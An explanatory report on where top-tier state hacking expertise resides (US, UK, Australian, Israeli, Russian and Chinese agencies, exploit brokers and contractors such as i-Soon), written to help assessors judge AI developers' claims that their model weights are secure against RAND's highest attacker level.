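# Who holds top-tier state hacking expertise, and how few they are

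## What is top-tier state intrusion tradecraft, and what does it take to hold it?

Intrusion tradecraft is the methods and judgement people use to plan a break-in to a computer network, carry it out and keep it hidden. Criminals have it, and so do the security testers companies hire to attack their own networks. A handful of states practise it at a level that few private defenders have knowingly met. The people who learned it at that level work mostly in secret, for intelligence agencies, military commands and the firms that supply them.

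Their knowledge now matters to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. What these companies most need to protect from theft are their model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's safeguards. If a developer says its weights are safe even from the strongest states, someone outside the team that built the defences has to decide whether to believe it. That assessor may be a regulator, an auditor or a red team (a group that attacks an organisation to test its defences), and cannot judge the claim without some idea of what the strongest states can do.

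AI developers already make security claims on a published scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the documents in which developers promise safeguards as their models grow more dangerous. It quotes one that sets protection against theft "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2", which is the second of five levels. The fifth concerns the strongest states. The reviewers found "generally aligned" vague, and pointed out that the scale describes defences that can "likely" stop an attacker without giving a probability.

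### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, published by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. They wanted companies and policymakers to share an understanding of how security measures translate into actual security, so they began by sorting attackers into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5.

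| Level | RAND's title | Comparable workforce | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Months | $1 million |
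| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people from several professions | Years | $1 billion |

RAND defines the top level as operations up to roughly the capability of 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion for a single target. These people come from computer security, human intelligence, physical operations and other professions, and their expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. They also have state infrastructure and access built up over decades, legal cover, and state resources such as the ability to intercept communications networks. RAND reserves this level for the handful of operations that the most capable states want most. The same states can run OC4 operations more than 100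 times a year.

Each level describes an operation, and the workforce figure indicates how strong that operation is. This distinction is easily lost when others cite the figure. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, shortened the definition to a "team of ~1,000 individuals", and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* gave "upwards of 1,000 personnel" as the size of the spying organisations. RAND did not count actual personnel, and its figure includes spies and people who do physical work as well as hackers. Estimating how many people in the world have the expertise requires other evidence.

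The billion-dollar figure needs similar care. RAND's budgets rise in round powers of ten, which suggests they reflect orders of magnitude agreed among experts more than sums taken from accounts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) groups attackers by what they have actually spent, and its tier for state-level spending begins at ten million dollars. It cautions that the record at the high end is thin, because such operations are rare and their financing is hard to reconstruct. A state's operation is also hard to price because, as RAND points out, a state that already maintains a stock of attack tools pays only the marginal cost of using them again, which may be a small part of what they cost to develop.

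RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably need help from the national security community. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still uses RAND's definition of the OC5 attacker.

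RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government national-security staff who specialised in information security and 14 people who worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do but differed widely on OC4 and OC5. They disagreed even more about defences. Some thought the measures RAND lists for SL3 would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. An assessor who consulted only one of them would get an answer that depended heavily on which one it was.

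RAND's scores give some idea of what separates a state's best effort (OC5) from its ordinary work (OC4). The experts estimated how likely attackers at each level were to succeed by each of 38 routes against an average technology company with basic defences. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. From OC4 to OC5, the scores for only six routes rise by two points, and none rises by more. Those six are reaching a network that has no outside connection, getting past physical access controls, carrying out an armed break-in, placing a candidate in the company's workforce, exerting leverage over the company, and obtaining access that the company approves.

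By these scores, a top-priority operation improves on OC4 more in spies and physical access than in hacking. But the experts disagreed especially widely about routes outside ordinary computer security. Also, OC4's digital scores against a weakly defended company are often already 5, the maximum, so the scores can't show how much better the top tier might do against a well-defended one.

### One operation, many jobs

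A hypothetical case shows how the work is divided. A government wants to steal the weights of a foreign company's AI model. It gives the task to its signals-intelligence agency, which collects intelligence from communications and computer systems.

A targeting analyst goes first and may work for months before anyone touches the company's network. The analyst finds out where the weights are likely to be, who administers the machines that hold them, which suppliers the company depends on and which employees could reach the files. This work probably matters more than the break-in itself. In *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Smeets, an ETH Zurich researcher who studies why states struggle to build cyber forces, cited a remark by Rob Joyce, who once ran the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Joyce's view is that success depends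 above all on knowing the target's network better than its owners do.

A vulnerability researcher takes the analyst's list of products and looks for flaws in them. The best find is a zero-day, a flaw that the product's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An exploit developer then writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw to gain access or control. One person can do both jobs, but they call for different temperaments. The researcher may search for a long time and find nothing, while the developer has to make the exploit work every time, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

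A tester then tries everything on a copy of the target's equipment. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges that most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel. According to Smeets, the attackers rebuilt the Iranian installation using centrifuges from Gaddafi's Libya and repeatedly ran their code against it. They needed nuclear scientists to make the copy accurate. An operation against an AI developer would presumably need people who know how a large computing cluster behaves.

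Meanwhile, infrastructure staff set up servers for the operation so that nothing leads back to the agency, and lawyers and senior officials decide whether it may go ahead. Operators start only once the servers are ready and the operation is approved. They work inside the target's network, and the US military calls them interactive on-net operators. Much of their job is deciding under uncertainty whether an odd response from a machine is a fault or a trap, and whether to go further or leave.

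If the network is closed at the point that matters, a human-intelligence officer looks for someone at the company or one of its suppliers who can help. In a top-tier operation, this search would probably start before the hackers had failed. AI Frontiers describes recruiters, hackers and logistics staff working on a single target at the same time, over years.

The longest phase of a successful operation is also the quietest. The operator rarely returns. The tester retests the tools whenever the company changes its software, infrastructure staff replace servers before anyone can link them to each other, and analysts read the stolen data and ask for more. RAND notes that most intrusions of this class go undiscovered for years.

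### Five elements that no one person holds

Smeets argues that an offensive capability has five elements: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. He puts people first, and includes lawyers, strategists and targeting specialists as well as developers and operators. Tools are the software that attackers use once they have a way in. Infrastructure covers both the servers behind an operation and the networks on which staff practise. Organisation includes a legal mandate to act in peacetime and close ties between the military and the intelligence services. Without these, a unit has little real work to learn from.

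Smeets argues that exploits are perhaps the least important of the five. He says most operations, particularly military ones, use flaws that the maker already knows about. WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most destructive attacks on record, spread through exploits leaked from US intelligence, and Smeets agrees that the damage would likely have been smaller without the leak. But he treats an exploit as one step among many. After it works, the attackers still have to widen their access, stay hidden and know what they came for.

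The ranking may need adjusting for an AI developer. Smeets describes how a country builds a cyber force and what most operations look like, and most targets leave known flaws unpatched. A developer that aims at SL4 or SL5 will have patched the known flaws and removed much of the software where new ones could turn up. A supply of zero-days therefore matters more against such a target, and RAND bases its SL4 requirements on an attacker who has large numbers of them. People still matter most, because someone has to find the flaws.

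Smeets also uses a comparison with theft to explain why skill at ordinary hacking does not carry over to top-tier intrusion. Almost anyone can smash the window of a parked car on a dark street and take a handbag. Taking one from a particular car while it is moving, at two in the afternoon, requires information, helpers and a rehearsed plan. Most hacking in the news resembles the first theft, because any victim will do. A state that wants one company's weights has to get past that company's defences, whatever they are.

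If capability is made up in this way, no individual has it. An exploit developer who leaves an agency keeps a real skill but loses the servers, the stock of tools, the access that colleagues built over decades, and the lawyers who could approve operations. What they can tell an assessor depends on the job they did there.

### Having done it, investigated it or read about it

Hands-on experience means having personally done the work of state intrusion, and it gives people a feel for how operations go wrong. Smeets lists some of the ways: attackers may never get in, be noticed early, or expose everything through a mistake in their own server set-up. Practice networks teach part of this. Some NATO members have military cyber units that have never carried out a disruptive operation and can train only on such networks, which Smeets does not consider equivalent to carrying out real operations.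 Experience also goes stale, and he doubts that a unit that carried out a difficult operation could necessarily repeat it ten years later, even with the same staff.

Incident responders, who investigate intrusions and remove the intruders, see real state operations in detail through the traces left in victims' networks. But those traces show only the methods the attacker chose to use there. Smeets says that agencies such as the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ pick the least difficult technique that will get them in, and escalate only when they must. If so, an investigator's findings show only the minimum the attacker is capable of. A state that entered through a careless supplier may have had far better methods that it didn't need, and the evidence from that case wouldn't show them.

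Everyone else relies on company reports on intrusions, leaked documents, journalism and scholarship. Smeets includes himself in this group. He has never held a security clearance, and he says former officials tell him after talks that he would see his conclusions were wrong if he knew what they had planned. RAND's interviews suggest that these officials may be right. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the high-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that even some senior security professionals have not heard of certain tools that states use, or assume the tools cannot work.

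Reading offers breadth, and people with access to secret records can still disagree. Smeets gives the example of the US campaign against Islamic State's online operations. Ash Carter, a former US defence secretary, thought the cyber options he received were limited and often not very effective, while some of the generals thought they had worked well. Both sides had seen the classified record. People who have carried out operations are good sources on how they run, but less reliable on how much they achieve.

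People who have carried out intrusions know things that don't reach those who have only read about them, partly because much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and find it hard to write down. Smeets reports that armed forces have trouble designing a course for hackers, because many of the best learned by playing around when they were young. The gap exists even where nothing is secret. Professional security testers break into systems legally and could in principle explain their work to anyone, yet *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), a study of such testers, reports no known earlier empirical research on how they choose which attacks to try.

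The other is compartmentation, the practice of limiting each cleared person to the secrets their task requires. It applies to facts that would be easy to write down. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends it to AI companies for protecting research ideas, and states that one of its purposes is to reduce the number of people who have complete knowledge. It has the same effect inside an intelligence agency. The vulnerability researcher in the invented case may never learn the name of the company, and the operator may use an exploit without knowing who found the flaw or how. Someone who spent ten years writing exploits there could know more than almost anyone about one kind of software and still not know how colleagues elsewhere in the building get an agent hired.

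## Which government agencies and military commands have the experience?

The jobs in that hypothetical theft exist mainly in signals-intelligence agencies and military cyber commands. Signals-intelligence agencies break into foreign networks to collect information and try to stay there unnoticed. Military cyber commands prepare to disrupt an enemy's systems, though they also spend much of their effort defending their own. Stealing model weights is a form of intelligence collection, so an AI developer's most likely top-tier opponent is an intelligence agency or a military unit that does intelligence work.

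Government agencies and military commands are often closely tied. In the United States, one officer serves as both director of the NSA and commander of US Cyber Command, an arrangement known as the dual hat. Congress repeatedly revisits whether to keep it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026).

Few of these agencies and commands publish staff numbers, and those that do count budget officers and network administrators along with hackers. The American figures, which are the most detailed, show that a published total can be much larger than the number of people who have worked inside a foreign network.

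### Counting the Americans

The NSA does not publish the size of its workforce. The best public description of its hacking unit, then called Tailored Access Operations, is a 2013 *Foreign Policy* article by Matthew Aid, a historian of the agency. He put the unit at more than 1,000 people, including analysts, targeting specialists, engineers, and hardware and software designers. About 600 of them were military and civilian hackers who worked in shifts around the clock in its operations centre. The figures are old, rest on unnamed sources, and predate the unit's reorganisation and renaming. But they are among the few public numbers for any country that separate operators from other staff.

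Cyber Command and the armed services are easier to count, thanks to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) identified 434 organisations in the Department of Defense that conduct cyberspace operations and 70 more that support them. The department had no list of its own. The auditors sent questionnaires to 134 organisations, then found another 360 through follow-up questions, briefing documents and internet searches.

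| Group, around the end of 2024 | Military and civilian staff | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| All 434 organisations conducting operations | 60,763 | 9,501 |
| Units the armed services keep for themselves | 45,442 | 1,189 |
| Organisations aligned with Cyber Command | 14,542 | 6,285 |
| Cyber Mission Force teams, part of the Cyber Command figure | 5,113 | 87 |
| The 70 supporting organisations, counted separately | 3,390 | Not counted |

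The largest figure is almost useless for estimating how many people carry out intrusions. US doctrine divides military cyberspace operations into three missions. Offensive operations include gaining unauthorised access to an adversary's networks. Defensive operations deal with intruders who have got past the Defense Department's security or are about to. DODIN operations, named after the Department of Defense Information Network, build, secure and maintain the department's own systems. GAO counted everyone assigned to an organisation, whatever their role, so a technician who keeps an air base's network running counts the same as someone working inside a foreign ministry's network.

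There are many such technicians. The Air Force alone has 22,363 people in units outside Cyber Command, and 20,046 of them, about a third of the military total, belong to communications squadrons that run networks. The 70 supporting organisations are even further from hacking work. Their 3,390 people handle budgets, personnel, policy and training, and some do so only part of the time. For example, all the policy staff at the Space Force's operations command also had other duties.

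GAO's total also omits special operations forces, whose numbers are classified. GAO excluded more than 3,000 Navy positions for cyber work aboard ships, mostly network maintenance, because those positions belong to the ship. More importantly, none of the categories GAO describes obviously covers the NSA's intelligence collectors, so the survey probably misses the people whose experience matters most to an AI developer.

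The size of the Cyber Mission Force is the closest figure to a count of people who might carry out intrusions. Its teams conduct Cyber Command's main operations and include about one in twelve of the 60,763. The Pentagon's 2015 cyber strategy planned 133 teams, of which 68 were defensive cyber protection teams. The rest were 27 combat mission teams, which support regional military commanders, 13 national mission teams, which counter foreign hackers who threaten the country, and 25 teams supporting those two groups. If that mix still roughly holds, between 2,500 and 3,000 people work in teams that could take part in an intrusion, including analysts and planners as well as operators.

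In December 2022, The Cipher Brief put the Cyber National Mission Force, one part of the larger force, at 39 teams and about 2,000 people, drawn from all the services and from civilian staff of the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. That figure also covers both offence and defence, since the National Mission Force has its own protection teams.

The table shows that organisations aligned with Cyber Command use 6,285 contractors, but only 87 of them are in the mission teams. Contractors evidently do a lot of work supporting the operations but are seldom on the teams that run them.

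### Training operators and keeping them

Cyber Command told GAO that it considers three jobs critical: the interactive on-net operator; the exploitation analyst, who studies a target network and plans the way through it; and the capabilities developer, who builds the tools. GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022) looked most closely at the operators because their training is long and expensive. Operators work largely on offensive operations, either to cause an effect or to gather information, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO: Cybercom and services not on same page tracking personnel*.

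Training and certification take from one to nearly three years. An Air Force officer can spend about three years in training before becoming certified, starting with six to nine months of general cyber warfare instruction. Army, Air Force and Marine Corps officials estimated the cost at $220,000 to $500,000 per person, excluding travel. GAO could not produce its own estimate because the cost varies with the training contract and the number of students.

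In 2022, how long operators had to serve after training depended on their military branch. The Navy and the Air Force required three years of active duty, which officials in both branches regarded as enough for about one assignment. The Army had only a general formula based on course length. GAO calculated that the formula would require about 1.9 years from officers and 2.4 from enlisted soldiers, but the Army struggled to apply it. Army regulations did not list the operator course, the classes had long gaps between them, and career counsellors lacked the information to work out how much service anyone owed. Some officers took a year-long course costing hundreds of thousands of dollars and left soon after they certified.

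The Marine Corps required no extra service for the training. A marine who started it as early as possible would finish with about 13 months left to serve. The Corps' cyber command had asked for a 54-month commitment from the start of the course, but didn't know whether it would get one. GAO recommended that the Army and the Marine Corps write clear rules, and the Department of Defense agreed.

A certification on a former operator's CV is therefore a poor guide to their experience. Of two people who passed the same course, one may have three years of operations behind them and the other one year, or hardly any. Even three years gives an operator little time to see many operations fail. Those with long hands-on experience are the ones who signed on again, and the services have trouble keeping them.

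The services pay to keep them, though unevenly. From 2020 the Army paid an extra $1,000 to $1,500 a month for critical roles such as operator, while the Navy paid its qualified operators $150 to $300. Army officials put the cost of replacing a certified enlisted operator at about $400,000, against a retention bonus of $92,000 spread over six years, so the bonus looks cheap if it persuades the operator to stay. In 2017, 100 of the Army's enlisted cyber specialists took retention bonuses worth $2.9 million in total. In 2021, 72 took $3.5 million, which raised the average bonus by about two thirds. These figures cover the whole career field, not just operators, and GAO does not show why fewer people took the bonus.

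Staffing figures for a whole career field can hide shortages in particular jobs. In 2021, the Army's main enlisted cyber career field, 17C, was at 98 percent of its authorised strength. But soldiers from that field fill eight jobs at Cyber Command, and command officials told GAO that three of them were critically understaffed. Those three were among the jobs the command valued most. Only the Navy tracked its people by the job they did. The other services could compile such figures, but it took effort, and officials generally did it only for occasions such as a congressional briefing.

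Warrant officers, the military's technical specialists, were scarcer still. In 2021, the Army had filled 68 percent of its posts for cyber warfare technicians. Courses cancelled during the pandemic explain part of that gap, and the Army was short of warrant officers generally. The shortage still matters because warrant officers normally teach the younger specialists.

More recent evidence suggests the same but includes fewer numbers. The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap*, from June 2026, describes frustration in both parties over the services' "chronic failure" to supply Cyber Command with people who are ready to work. *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now ties extra pay to proven skill in five jobs, at basic, senior and master levels. Three are the jobs that Cyber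 Command called critical in 2022, and the other two are defensive analyst jobs, one covering individual machines and the other networks.

The scheme's new rates were lower than the Army's existing payments for troops at the basic and senior levels in nearly all five jobs. Across the services, the potential losses ranged from $100 to $1,000 a month. To avoid immediate cuts, the Pentagon let people keep the higher of the old and new rates until the end of September 2027. After that, pay will depend only on skill level and special duties. The scheme may reward the few masters, but the people at risk of a cut include those who would become masters in a few years, and other employers want them too.

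The Pentagon told Lawrence that, since it announced the scheme in June, more than 21 percent of the Cyber Mission Force had earned higher qualifications. Four months is too short to train an operator from scratch, so the rise more likely reflects people moving up a level or being certified for skills they already had. The Pentagon declined to break the figure down, citing operational security, so nobody outside can tell whether the three jobs that were understaffed in 2021 have since been filled.

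### Departures and reorganisation in the United States

In April 2025, the Trump administration dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command, and removed his civilian deputy at the NSA, Wendy Noble. The following month, the press reported that the agency planned to cut up to 2,000 civilian staff. Losing civilians matters more than losing a director, because directors do not run intrusions and take little tradecraft with them when they leave. Military staff rotate through the NSA on assignments of a few years, while civilians can stay for decades and presumably hold much of the agency's knowledge of what worked against which target.

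It is unknown how much of that institutional memory the agency lost, because it has not said how many of those leaving came from its hacking unit and how many from personnel or purchasing. Voluntary schemes tend to attract people who are close to retirement or have good offers elsewhere, which is often true of experienced operators and exploit developers. So it is likely that somewhat more American experience now sits outside government than in 2024, and that the agency has fewer people to teach its recruits. Former staff are still not free to talk about their work.

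The Cyber Command 2.0 reform, which includes the new pay scheme, is an attempt to keep more expertise in-house. It grew out of a new model for supplying cyber forces that the Pentagon announced in November 2025. In August 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the reform the command's largest transformation in more than 16 years. *Hegseth's Cybercom 2.0* (ANI, 2026) reports that he promised to replace the old ways of managing talent with a merit-based system. If the reform works, operators will have reason to spend their careers getting better at one job. Under the older pattern, the services rotate people by their own rules and can move a trained operator elsewhere after one assignment. It is too early for results, and the transitional pay rules suggest that many troops do not yet hold the qualifications the new system rewards.

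Expansion, however, may dilute experience. Army officials told GAO in 2022 that they planned to roughly double the service's cyber forces within five years. The head of Army Cyber Command said in October 2026 that the Army would build an exact replica of its expeditionary 11th Cyber Battalion within months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army to stand up second expeditionary cyber battalion in coming months*). The Army can copy the battalion's structure quickly, but the new unit will have to take experienced people from existing ones or wait for new people to gain experience, so the average member of both battalions may have less of it for some years.

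The proposal for a separate US Cyber Force faces the same problem. Each service now recruits, trains and pays its own cyber troops and supplies a set number of teams to Cyber Command. Supporters of a new service blame this arrangement for shortages and uneven training. A commission led by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, two Washington think tanks, set out a design in June 2026. It proposed 20,000 active-duty troops, up to 5,000 part-time members of a Cyber Guard and up to 6,000 civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Push for Separate ‘Cyber Force’ Builds, but Questions Remain*. Breaking Defense (2026) put the initial budget at $10 billion or more.

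Twenty thousand is nearly four times the number of staff in today's Cyber Mission Force teams. A new service could set one standard of pay and training and keep operators in the job longer, which would probably help. But it would start with only the experience it received from the existing services.

Two former heads of Cyber Command, Haugh and his predecessor, Paul Nakasone, oppose creating a new cyber service. They told a National Academies committee in 2025 that it would take too long to build and would risk a top-heavy bureaucracy and confusion over who defends the other services' networks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former CYBERCOM Commanders Urge Caution on Push for New Military Cyber Service*. Both men ran the existing system, so they know it well but also have reasons to defend it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected the new service by 14 votes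 to 13. The main argument against it, The Record reports, was that Congress should wait for the National Academies' study, due later in the year. For now, American military experience remains spread across four services, which count it in different ways.

### Britain, Australia and Israel

Britain's experience is mainly in GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee publishes GCHQ's headcount, which was around 7,000 in the early 2020s. That total includes linguists, mathematicians, administrators and the staff of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies and the public on cyber defence. The government does not publish how many people carry out intrusions.

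The National Cyber Force, which the government announced in 2020, draws its people from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the defence ministry's research laboratory. Its job is to disrupt adversaries, while the agencies continue to collect intelligence. According to press reports at its launch, it had a few hundred staff and aimed to have about 3,000 within a decade, but the government does not publish its current size. The force said in a 2023 paper on its principles that it carries out operations daily. If so, its members get real practice, which according to Smeets some military cyber units in NATO have never had. But someone who has spent a career there may know less than a colleague at GCHQ about staying hidden in a company's network for five years.

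In 2022 the Australian government announced REDSPICE, a plan to give the Australian Signals Directorate, its signals-intelligence agency, A$9.9 billion over ten years and about 1,900 new jobs. Ministers said it would roughly double the agency's size and triple its offensive capability. The official description of the jobs covers analysts, technologists, and corporate and enabling staff, with no separate number for operators, so the total doesn't show how many operators the agency will gain. New hires also take time to become experienced. If Australian operators need anything like the American training time, someone who joined in 2024 may only recently have started operational work.

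Israel's Unit 8200 is part of military intelligence. The army does not publish its size, but press accounts usually put it at 5,000 or more people, including those who work on interception, translation and analysis as well as hacking. The unit relies heavily on conscripts, most of them in their late teens or early twenties. It selects them from nearly a whole generation and puts some on real operations very early. Most leave after a few years, though some technical recruits sign on for longer. Many Israelis have therefore served in the unit, but fewer have spent ten years doing its hardest work, and "8200 veteran" on a CV can describe either a translator or an exploit developer.

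### Russia and China

None of the three Russian services publishes the size of its hacking units. Outsiders learn about these units largely from indictments and government attributions, which describe particular people and operations.

The SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, specialises in collecting intelligence covertly. In 2021 the United States and Britain blamed it for the SolarWinds operation, in which attackers hid malicious code in a software company's updates to enter government agencies and firms. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that year that his company believed more than 1,000 engineers had probably worked on the attack. That number matches RAND's figure for a top-tier operation, but Smith did not explain how Microsoft reached it, and it is hard to count attackers reliably from the traces they leave in victims' networks.

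The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, is better known for disruption and for leaking stolen documents. A 2018 US indictment describes how 12 of its officers divided the work: some sent deceptive emails, others developed and monitored the malware, and more senior officers supervised. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers from one GRU unit over attacks that included NotPetya. One officer appears in both cases, so together they name 17 people. That is a minimum for two operations units, and it isn't enough to estimate the GRU's total hacking workforce.

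The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, also spies abroad. In 2023 US agencies and their allies attributed an espionage tool called Snake to the FSB's Center 16 and traced its development back to late 2003. Keeping one tool working and mostly hidden for almost twenty years requires people who remember why earlier versions failed, or a good way of passing on that knowledge. This record is better evidence than a headcount would be for judging whether a service could stay inside an AI developer's network.

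China's hackers are the hardest to count. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told Congress in 2023 that they would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if the bureau worked only on China. The comparison shows the scale of the FBI's problem, but Wray did not define "hacker", and the figure covers people of every skill level.

China moved its military hackers into a new Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015, then dissolved that force in April 2024 and created a separate Cyberspace Force. It has not published the size of either force, and outside estimates are rough. In 2013 the American security firm Mandiant estimated that the army's Unit 61398 employed hundreds or perhaps thousands of people, based partly on the size of the unit's building in Shanghai.

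The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, is more likely to have the expertise needed to steal from a company. It works through provincial and city branches as well as its headquarters, and US indictments have tied separate hacking groups to its offices in Tianjin, Hainan and Hubei. Skill may therefore vary a lot between branches, so a case that exposes one branch is weak evidence of how skilled the best ones are. The ministry publishes no staff numbers, and even a full list of its officers would miss many of its hackers, because several of those indicted worked for private companies.

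## What do contractors, exploit developers and spyware firms know?

Private companies also work for Western intelligence services, and many governments buy part of what they need to break into networks. The sellers range from large defence contractors to researchers working alone. Some know as much about a particular phone or browser as anyone inside an agency, but few see how an agency uses what they sell.

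The fullest public account of this trade is *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen's (2025) study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She interviewed about thirty people, including founders of exploit companies, officials who buy from them, and current and former intelligence officers from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). She also collected data on hacking competitions. Many of her sources are anonymous or past and present colleagues, and one is her husband, as she acknowledges. Her account of the American market is close to first-hand, but for China she relies more on leaked files, published rules and outside analysts.

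### From a flaw to an agency

A vulnerability researcher usually starts by searching a product's code, which may run to millions of lines, for small mistakes. Many are of no use to an attacker. When a mistake is useful, somebody has to turn it into an exploit, then find out how often the exploit fails and which versions of the product it works on. A single exploit is seldom enough on a modern phone or business system, so attackers usually need a chain of them, each opening the way for the next. The product's maker can break the chain by fixing any one of the flaws.

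An exploit for a widely used product may take six to eighteen months of full-time work, according to DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees. That estimate dates from early 2025, before the latest AI tools for finding flaws. In the early 2000s an exploit took days or weeks, but companies such as Apple and Google have since added layers of protection and now fix flaws quickly. Each product takes so long to learn that researchers have little reason to study a second one, so even a veteran may know only one browser or phone system well.

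Selling an exploit can be almost as hard as writing it. Agencies don't advertise what they want, so a researcher without government contacts usually sells to a broker, who may sell to another broker. The last seller is often a prime contractor, a company that contracts directly with the government. Large defence firms such as RTX and L3Harris fill this role because they have staff with security clearances and audited accounts, and can survive a year of low sales. They subcontract much of the research to small firms. Foreigners generally cannot hold US clearances, but interviewees said some work on these contracts through several layers of middlemen.

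Each layer between the researcher and the agency adds to the price. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who doesn't know the market might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and the agency that finally buys it might pay $750,000 to $1 million.

These layers also mean that the agency may never learn who found the flaw, and the researcher may never learn which government bought it. Some agencies refuse to tell their suppliers which products interest them, so a firm can spend months on an exploit that its customer never intended to buy. Others have bought a company's entire catalogue to conceal which item they wanted. In effect, these practices extend compartmentation to people outside the agency. They also leave the agency unsure whether its exploit is unique, since a broker may have sold it twice or another researcher may have found the same flaw.

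One former company founder, the only direct source for this figure, says most researchers leave the trade within ten years. They may leave because income is irregular, foreign intelligence services approach them at conferences, North Korean hackers have repeatedly tried to steal their tools, and other security work is safer. Many of those who leave stay in the security industry, so some of their knowledge should reach companies that defend networks.

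Exploit developers take a long time to replace. Several firms said that university graduates need a year or more of further training before they can produce anything saleable, and few courses provide it. In a ten-year career, someone who trained for one year and then worked alone for nine would finish six to eighteen major exploits, at six to eighteen months each. Teams work differently, but this calculation helps explain why interviewees put the number of people worldwide who consistently produce such exploits in the low hundreds.

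### American and Chinese supply

The United States has no single route into this work. Students mostly learn to hack in university clubs and at "capture the flag" contests, in which teams attack simulated systems. The NSA recognises 461 university centres for cybersecurity but has certified only 21 to teach cyber operations. The US Cyber Open, the leading government-supported contest, attracts about 2,000 people, while China's ten biggest national contests attract an average of more than 11,000 each.

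American firms make up part of the difference by hiring in Europe, South America and the other Five Eyes countries. This dependence shows in the hardest hacking contests. In the 2024 contest final at the DEF CON conference, none of the top twelve teams was entirely American, although a joint US-Canadian team won. At Pwn2Own Ireland the same year, where researchers break into real products, four of the 17 teams were American, which was still more than from any other country.

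Contest numbers are only a rough guide to the supply of exploit developers. Most entrants will never write an exploit that an agency would buy, and the best Chinese researchers are largely missing from Western contests. In 2018 China effectively barred its hackers from competing abroad and required organisers of domestic contests to report any flaws found there to the Ministry of Public Security, the national police.

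In 2021 the Chinese government ordered software companies operating in China, including foreign ones, to report flaws in their products to it within 48 hours. The Ministry of State Security also runs a national database of flaws, and the number of companies supplying it with technical support rose from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. These rules give the Chinese state a supply of flaws from people who never chose to sell to it. A company engineer who reports a bug as the law requires may never learn whether an intelligence officer has used it.

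The two countries also buy differently. American agencies want stealth, so they test exploits heavily and avoid anything that might expose an operation. This makes buying slow and favours large contractors. In China, even city governments sign short contracts directly with local hacking firms. Chinese officials face few consequences when an operation is exposed, so they tolerate methods that are easier to detect and keep using exploits after defenders discover them.

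Analysts told DeSombre Bernsen that China's best teams seem to get new exploits first and pass them to weaker teams once the secret is out. Attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software in 2021 fit this account. One Chinese group was using a flaw two days before a Taiwanese researcher reported it to Microsoft, and several others had it before Microsoft released a fix in March. It is hard to believe that so many groups found it independently within two months. The mass attacks after the fix are weaker evidence, because attackers could have learned of the flaw by studying the fix.

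If the analysts are right, teams that got their exploits second-hand carried out many of the publicly known Chinese intrusions. Anyone who judges China's top tier by those cases will probably underestimate it.

### Inside i-Soon

In February 2024, someone posted internal chats, contracts and marketing material from i-Soon, a hacking contractor based in Chengdu. The files show that, besides writing exploits, the company sold intrusions to order, data it had already stolen, and software that helped officials choose and pursue targets. Its website had listed more than 56 clients, many of them provincial and city police offices, including some forces about the size of Pittsburgh's.

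i-Soon was small. In a chat from January 2022, its founders compared their team of 100 with the 10,000 people they believed larger rivals had. The company took subcontracted work from one of those rivals, Qi An Xin, and went to other firms for flaws and tools when it had none of its own. The Ministry of Public Security also supplied contractors. It received the flaws that researchers demonstrated at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, and passed unfinished ones to private companies to turn into working exploits.

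US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees in March 2025. They alleged that the company asked about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and that it sometimes hacked victims on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. A senior i-Soon employee could therefore follow an operation from the choice of victim to the sale of the data, which an American exploit developer could rarely do.

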